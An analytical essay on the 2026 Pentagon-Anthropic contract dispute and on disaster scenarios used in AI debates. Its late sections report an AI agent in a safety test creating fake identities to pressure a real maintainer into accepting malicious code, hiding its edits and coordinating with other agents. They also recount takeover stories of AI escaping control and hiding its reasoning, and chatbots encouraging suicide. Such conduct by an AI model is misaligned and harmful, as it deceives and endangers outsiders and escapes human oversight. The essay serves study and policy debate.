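American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and software from the contractor Palantir. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model they could use for classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

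Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. By January 2026, those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in a lawsuit over the dispute. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and kills its targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

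In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can piece together about a person. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. Michael said the government, not individual companies, should decide how to use the technology.

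If everyone was sincere, the clauses prohibited things nobody planned to do and would matter only if a later official changed the plan. Anthropic wanted them in case that happened, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in such a decision.

### One question, two missiles

The missile question became public on the evening of 24 February 2026, a few hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, dated the exchange to early December and said it concerned hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Later that week the Washington Post published a different version, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. There, a defence official said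 Michael had asked in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Post treated this as the meeting Semafor had reported, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

Officials gave much the same account of Amodei's answer in both versions. People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The official who spoke to the Post summarised the reply as an offer to take a call and work something out. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that the military would need Anthropic's permission "patently false", and said every draft the company had proposed would have let Claude support missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception for missile defence.

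Michael later said in a sworn declaration, dated 24 March, that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had "expressed that DoW would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. This supports the December date and the phone call, but the passage, as Judge Lin quoted it, does not mention a missile or name Amodei.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have offered to write missile defence into the contract and also told officials to call about emergencies that nobody had thought to list. An official who found the second idea absurd might have remembered it as the answer to the missile question. This is a guess, since nobody has published a recording or minutes. The two sides exchanged draft terms by email from the day of the meeting, and Judge Lin, who had those emails, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought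 any control over military decisions beyond its usage policy.

### What the question did to the argument

The missile question does not address how often Claude picks the wrong target or whether the law on buying Americans' personal data is strict enough, both of which bear on the merits of the contract. It has no connection with surveillance, so even someone who found it completely convincing would have had no reason to give up the surveillance clause. It also has little to do with autonomous killing, because there is nobody aboard a warhead.

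The missile question turned the dispute into one about whether a private company would stand in the way while the country was under attack. Anthropic had asked to exclude two uses, and officials were now describing this as an attempt to take command. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and he later explained that this referred to the remark about the phone call. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump wrote that Anthropic's selfishness was putting American lives at risk.

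It is harder to say how much the scenario caused the rupture. Officials told the Post that it was a flashpoint, along with an incident after the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But the administration had other grievances. Anthropic had criticised its policy on selling AI chips to China, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous October. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Post that the clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". The missile story may have served more to justify the break than to cause it.

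### Would a language model matter?

Neither published account describes a test of whether Claude could stop a missile, and Claude probably could not help with the part of missile defense that happens in flight.

The United States keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a small number of intercontinental missiles. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Satellites detect the launch, radars track the warhead, computers calculate where an interceptor could meet it, and officers decide whether to fire. The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. The main difficulty is telling the warhead from decoys and debris and then hitting it in space, and specialised software has to solve these problems many times a second. A language model writes its output piece by piece and sometimes makes mistakes, so it is a poor tool for steering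 an interceptor. In December 2025 the country had few defences against hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre on the way, because it was short of sensors and interceptors.

Claude could plausibly help earlier or later, by sifting intelligence for signs of a coming launch, writing and checking the interceptors' software, or summarising a confusing stream of reports for a commander. These uses could be valuable, but they are mostly desk work, which Anthropic's terms already allowed.

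The gain from removing the two clauses also depends on what the military could have done with them in place. If Anthropic's drafts permitted missile defence, as the company says, dropping the remaining limits would have added nothing on the day of the attack. In the decision rule set out earlier, d would be zero, so a larger loss would make no difference. If the officials are right that the contract required a phone call, an officer could still have used Claude without calling, because no technical barrier enforced the limits, and argued about the contract afterwards. It is hard to imagine a court punishing anyone for that.

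The Pentagon could also have turned to other suppliers, although this was a weaker option in December, when Claude was the only model on classified networks. By late February xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI reached a deal soon afterwards.

### Leading by exception

A senior Pentagon official gave Albergotti a good short argument against a carve-out: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Soldiers in combat do not have time to work out which clause covers an action. A list of permitted emergencies will also leave some out. If negotiators needed a special clause for missiles, an officer might reasonably wonder whether drone swarms, or an attack nobody had imagined, would need one too.

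Yet the armed forces routinely use exceptions. Rules of engagement and lists of protected sites set out what soldiers may not do and when the prohibition lifts. The Pentagon has already written an exception for this kind of emergency. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new systems that select and attack targets by themselves, but exempts supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks. The exemption does not cover the defence of the whole country, but it shows that officials were able to describe the emergency in advance.

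By the test set out earlier, missile defence is a nearly ideal case for a written exception, and a requirement to phone the company would be the worst arrangement. So the officials had good reason to be angry if Amodei gave the answer they reported, but hardly any if such an exception was on offer.

The official's objection is stronger as a point about who writes the rules. Soldiers accept limits that come from Congress, treaties and their own commanders. Anthropic is none of these, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set these terms, and that haggling between a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive is a poor substitute. This is a serious argument against private red lines, but it does not depend on the missile scenario. The Pentagon could also have acted on it by choosing another supplier.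 In a public statement that week, Anthropic offered to help with the switch and to keep its models available in the meantime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Post that cancelling the contract was the solution.

### Michael's other scenarios

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports two more emergencies that Michael described in a podcast interview in March. The first arose after the Maduro raid, when an Anthropic employee asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Palantir told the Pentagon about the inquiry, which Anthropic called routine. Michael recalled thinking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation, with troops in danger. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier.

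This scenario is better than the missile one because something like it has happened. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military had its own version, whose monitoring software could not block requests, and tested each model before using it. Even so, the model could have refused a request at a bad moment, or the network could have failed.

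But the way to fix reliance on one supplier is to use several, and Michael told the podcast that he wanted all the leading models on the same terms because he needed redundancy. Dropping the two clauses would not have prevented an outage. It might not have prevented a refusal either, because refusals come from a model's training, and a contract can change without anyone retraining the model.

Michael's second scenario was sabotage, in which a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it gave the military false answers or ignored instructions. This is possible in principle, since researchers have shown that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a language model and that testers may miss it. But the risk applies to every supplier, and by the time of Judge Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.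 The government considered Anthropic different because it could not trust the company, and its evidence for that was mostly Anthropic's stance in the negotiations and its public criticism.

On 17 March the government also made a more dramatic claim, when Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

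### The scenarios on the other side

People who wanted to keep the limits also raised frightening scenarios. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic said that unreliable autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. OpenAI's robotics engineer Caitlin Kalinowski cited the same two dangers when she resigned over her company's deal with the Pentagon.

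During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can track and engage targets largely automatically, mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Those batteries did not use a language model and had been engineered over years, which if anything suggests more caution about a general-purpose system. The case also counts against Anthropic's carve-out, because the company was willing to let Claude automate missile defence, the same task the Patriot batteries were performing.

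Anthropic has not published figures for how often Claude would choose a wrong target, or compared its error rate with a tired soldier's. Its claim about reliability rests on its own training and testing. The company also stood to gain from its stance, which the Post noted was popular with employees and could help it recruit engineers. And the Pentagon had said it did not intend to use autonomous weapons. If so, the harm that the clause would prevent was unlikely in the near term, just as a missile attack was. But the clause would also have restricted the military very little, because it banned something the military did not intend to do. Permission for all lawful uses would apply every day, not only in emergencies, and would cover whatever a later administration thinks is lawful.

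The most quoted evidence about AI in a crisis came from King's College London in the same month as the ultimatum. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar there, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, each model chose from a range of actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and explained its reasoning.

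In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered, and all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 tended to be restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The missile question also involves a deadline.

The five questions apply to this result too. The crises were invented, so the models may have been playing to win, as people do in strategy games. The study had no human players for comparison. Twenty-one games among three models cannot show how often the same thing would happen in real crises. No government has proposed letting a chatbot launch warheads, and the Pentagon told the Post that its policy still required a human in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

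A narrower worry remains despite these objections. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, asked how much AI advice would influence the human who makes the decision. If a model tends to recommend escalation when time is short, a commander with ten minutes to decide may get bad advice and have no chance to check it. That is a reason to test models under deadlines before anyone relies on them, whichever contract governs their use. Neither disputed clause would have prevented the military from asking Claude for advice.

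### In court

Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on the afternoon of 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude companies whose products could expose its systems to enemy sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The military would have up to six months to phase out Claude.

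The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which have disagreed.

In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the law at issue was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover open disagreement over contract terms. The government could have acted without giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond if it had shown real urgency, but she found that it had shown none.

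The officials' conduct made the urgency hard to believe. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, a step that would have treated the company as essential. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed with Anthropic how to use the company's next model, Mythos. The record also contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the Pentagon was legally required to consider.

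The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April it refused to suspend the label while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". The emergency was real this time, because the United States was at war with Iran. But the military had been using Claude in that war to help identify targets, which was also a reason to doubt that officials considered the software dangerous.

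At the oral argument in May, two of the three judges focused on the nature of the technology. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the label, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job.

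The two courts thus put different questions to much the same evidence. Lin looked for some reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. The appeals majority asked whether the secretary could reasonably refuse to accept that risk, a much easier test for the government to pass. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the majority's approach. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to apply a label that Congress designed for saboteurs.

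The missile scenario played little visible part in the litigation. Neither Lin's account of the facts nor the Clearinghouse's summary of the appeal mentions a missile, and Lin reports the December meeting only through Michael's sentence about calling Anthropic in real time. The government's legal case relied on a different emergency, in which Anthropic tampers with its own model. The missile scenario appeared in newspapers in the week of the ultimatum, but the government did not defend it before judges, who could have asked for evidence that Claude can intercept missiles.

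On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force, but the one Lin struck down does not.

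## Disaster scenarios used to argue for restraint with AI

Dario Amodei used an imagined plague to argue that the country needed tighter restrictions on AI, two and a half years before Pentagon officials used an imagined missile to argue that Anthropic restricted its models too much. Since Amodei's warning, people who want restraint have also written book-length accounts of an AI takeover and pointed to real people who died after long conversations with chatbots.

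### From a Senate hearing to a laboratory

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he reported that Anthropic and outside experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply it. Models at the time filled in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, he saw a substantial risk that, without suitable guardrails, models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

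The condition about guardrails was soon left out. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a sentence without it, after which Amodei called the danger "a grave threat to U.S. national security". The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added that the risk could cause human extinction. Amodei had treated the two separately, listing biological misuse as a danger for the next few years and extinction as a long-term one that "might sound like science fiction".

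Outsiders could not check the evidence, because he only outlined the study and offered senators private briefings on the rest. He described the probability only as "substantial". But he asked for less than the scenario might suggest, mainly compulsory safety tests before release, better protection against model theft, and public money for research on testing. He accepted that this might slow AI development a good deal. An uncertain warning is a better argument for testing than for a ban, because tests help to estimate how likely the danger is.

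AI companies then wrote the scenario into their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came to require stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. The main safeguard was a set of filters that block a narrow range of questions and leave the rest of the model available, so the company could reasonably adopt it without confirmation.

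Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Making a working virus takes much more than a good plan, though, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help people with laboratory work.

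Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them any technique or told them which materials to use. The tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

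The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

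Before the results came in, subject experts and champion forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attack would be harder than the trial because it would also require buying materials and setting up a laboratory. But companies have replaced the models of mid-2025 several times, and a trained biologist might get much more out of them than a beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

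Even a modest increase in risk could matter if the potential loss is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that novices without AI would cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion once in a thousand years. If AI made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add an expected loss of $4 billion a year. That would probably justify filters on biology questions, but it would be a weak argument for withholding models from everybody, since filters would remove much of the added risk and cost far less.

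Companies now describe their latest models as more dangerous than those in the trial. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns known weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. These are a developer's judgments of its own products, and no published trial has yet tested models of this generation with novices in a laboratory. So the evidence counts against the claim that chatbots had enabled untrained people to make viruses by summer 2025, but it leaves the question open for late 2026.

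### Takeover stories, with and without dates

In April 2025 five writers led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose models speed up its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of them. By March, 200,000 copies of the next model are doing the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed, and the safety team cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. In one of the story's two endings the developers slow down, and in the other they race on until an AI that runs much of the world kills everyone with a biological agent. The New England Skeptical Society (2026) called the second ending "a sci-fi worst-case scenario".

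The five writers say they aim for predictive accuracy, but they also call the task impossible and the story one of many possible futures. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. For 2027 they thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. They say they are not recommending anything, and in a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, they add that they hope the events will not happen.

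The date in the title of *AI 2027* was slightly out of date at publication. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. In July 2025 they announced changes that moved their median date for superhuman programming back by a year and a half. In November they added a note at the top saying they did not know when such AI would arrive, and in December they replaced a graph whose curve they had generated incorrectly. Few forecasters correct themselves so openly, but many people will have heard the title without hearing about the corrections.

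Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely date but still thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be some other year. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, predicted that readers would look back on the AI 2027 scenario as too fast. Such scenarios leave out unlikely events, but usually at least one happens and causes a delay.

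A plot this detailed also invites the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story to be more probable than the general outcome. The general outcome is more probable because it can happen in many ways. If developers could lose control of AI in 500 different ways, each with a 0.02% chance, the total chance of losing control would be about 10%. A critic who shows that Chinese spies could never steal the model rules out only a few of those ways and hardly changes the total, and a reader who finds the theft believable learns equally little about the total.

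Some steps in a disaster scenario matter more than others because nearly every version of the story needs them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and switch to strings of numbers that people cannot read, which helps them hide what they are doing. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI systems keep reasoning in mostly honest English, people will notice bad behaviour much more easily and the story becomes considerably more hopeful. This admission is useful because researchers can check how models reason long before anyone could check whether the ending comes true.

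Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, included a takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable and sets it to work overnight on famous mathematical problems. Sable hides aims that its makers did not intend. It copies itself out of the company's control, obtains money, and recruits people who do not know whom they are working for. Eventually it arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend more and more on AI for medicine and labour, and in the end Sable no longer needs them.

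Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this plot. They consider the outcome easy to predict and the route to it hard, just as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play.

People can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur because such programs were built to win and have done so countless times. But the two sides dispute whether a future AI would want something incompatible with human survival and whether it could get it, and the story of Sable assumes both. The book argues for these claims in other chapters, so readers should judge those chapters rather than the story. The story also gives no dates, so it has needed less revision than the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, and it is harder for events to count against it.

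### The defence of imagining disasters

Long before he wrote about Sable, Yudkowsky argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, a 2008 chapter, that the availability heuristic makes people underrate disasters that have never happened. He drew on research which found that people who live beside rivers tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst one possible. Building a dam could even raise the average yearly loss, because people took fewer precautions once the small floods stopped, and the rare flood that overwhelmed the dam then did much more damage. By this argument, people will neglect the danger of human extinction most of all, because nobody can remember one.

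People have no memory of disasters that have never happened, which is a good reason to distrust the feeling that such disasters are impossible. But this doesn't show that people underrate any particular danger, because they also have no memory of disasters that never will happen. As with Pascal's mugging, the size of a possible disaster is not evidence that it will happen.

Films may also have given people a substitute for memories of an AI disaster. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that people kept opening discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were cases to learn from. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so those events are not a sample of what might happen. Yudkowsky added that a disclaimer does not solve the problem, because listeners still start from the film and only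 adjust from there.

The warning also applies to Sable, whose authors knew how they wanted the story to end. *AI 2027* tried to guard against this. Its writers wrote each period before deciding on the next, discarded the whole draft and started over, and tried out the situations in about 25 role-playing exercises. This makes the story more consistent with their beliefs, but it does not make those beliefs more likely to be true. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggested it could be read as either a forecast or speculative fiction, and recommended both.

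The strongest defence of disaster scenarios, familiar from the 9/11 Commission, is that nobody can plan without concrete stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games over Taiwan, and write that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has protected its models well enough to stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign government. Whether real AI companies are any better protected would be worth knowing even if nothing else in the story came true, because a stolen model is dangerous in many other scenarios too. A precaution that makes sense in only one scenario deserves much more suspicion. Demanding an end to all development of advanced AI because of one scenario would mean relying on its ending, which is the part the writers know least about.

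### Deaths linked to chatbots

Some of the stories used to argue for restraint are about real deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed his plans with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

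Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide, and sometimes assisted it. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

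In a case of this kind, the chat records show what the software wrote, and a reply that encourages a suicidal teenager is a serious product fault whatever happened next. It is harder to establish that the reply caused the death, because a court has to decide what the teenager would have done without it. Evidence about timing and his reactions to particular messages can help, and courts regularly settle similar questions about medicines and doctors.

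One case, or even a dozen, is almost no evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if they were typical, around 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would leave behind conversations that are terrible to read. If ChatGPT prevented one in ten of those deaths, tens of thousands would still occur. If it caused an extra 1%, or about 720 deaths, nobody could detect the increase by collecting cases.

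OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people each week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show whether those conversations left them better or worse off. There is some evidence of benefit from a 2024 study of about a thousand students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports about a different product, so they prove little, but people whom a chatbot has helped do not file lawsuits and seldom appear in the news.

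How much the frequency matters depends on the decision. A judge hearing one family's claim does not need to know it. Attorneys general who allege that a company misled the public about safety need some idea of how often the protections fail, and a court can order OpenAI to hand over records that would help show this. A legislature that wants to ban teenagers from using chatbots needs the most information about frequency, because a ban would also remove whatever help chatbots give them. Narrower measures, such as ending certain conversations or alerting a parent, have such small drawbacks that even a low frequency could justify them.

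Soares told the *Guardian* in September 2025 that Raine's case was an early form of the problem described in his book, since nobody at OpenAI had wanted the chatbot to behave as it did. The case is fair evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but much weaker evidence that AI could take over, because a chatbot that goes along with a despairing user has not formed a plan of its own.

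### When part of the story happens

A case from July 2026 more closely resembled the takeover stories. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve hidden data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

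In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents used the accounts it left behind. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

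People quickly interpreted this in line with what they already believed. *Scientific American* ran Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told CTech that Anthropic did not have as good a handle on its models as it thought. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' anti-hacking filters. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without exceeding its limits.

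Both reactions have some merit, but they differ on how likely the incident was if the takeover story is wrong. An event should change a listener's mind only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Suppose someone gives the takeover story a 10% chance of being broadly right. If an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if the story is right, and a 45% chance otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 18%. If Willison is right that it was almost as likely either way, say 80% if the story is wrong, their estimate should rise only to about 11%.

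The incident showed that an AI system could invent people to deceive a stranger without being asked to, an idea that sceptics could dismiss as science fiction before July. The general tendency did not surprise Anthropic, which had written when it released Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. But unlike the AI systems in takeover stories, the agent did not break out of the secure environment or try to preserve itself, and it was pursuing the task that the institute had set.

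The total number of runs is known for this incident, unlike for the chatbot cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is not a guide to ordinary use, because it comes from one difficult exercise under permissive conditions and the runs influenced each other through the abandoned accounts. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. The company had searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from its own testing and training, and found nothing else as serious. In October it reported further cases that it considered minor.

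The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. During the attack the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every replay, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

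The model often justified itself with bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. This differs from Sable's secret ambitions, but it suggests that telling a model the facts may not be enough. The researchers could see this reasoning only because the model still reasoned in readable English, which is also the condition for the more hopeful outcome in *AI 2027*.

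Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1, which had a rate of 0.3% in these challenges, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a set of Anthropic's own simulations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

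Remedies much narrower than halting AI development exist for the danger this incident revealed. The institute now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that an agent can solve the task in the intended way. These steps might well have prevented the attack. They would be less reliable against a more capable model, and the institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

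The newer models' better results are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested in only 2% of the simulated runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. The later models may attack less because Anthropic has trained them better, or because they recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which, and the institute is trying to make its simulations harder to distinguish from the real internet.

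## What experiments find about AI disaster stories

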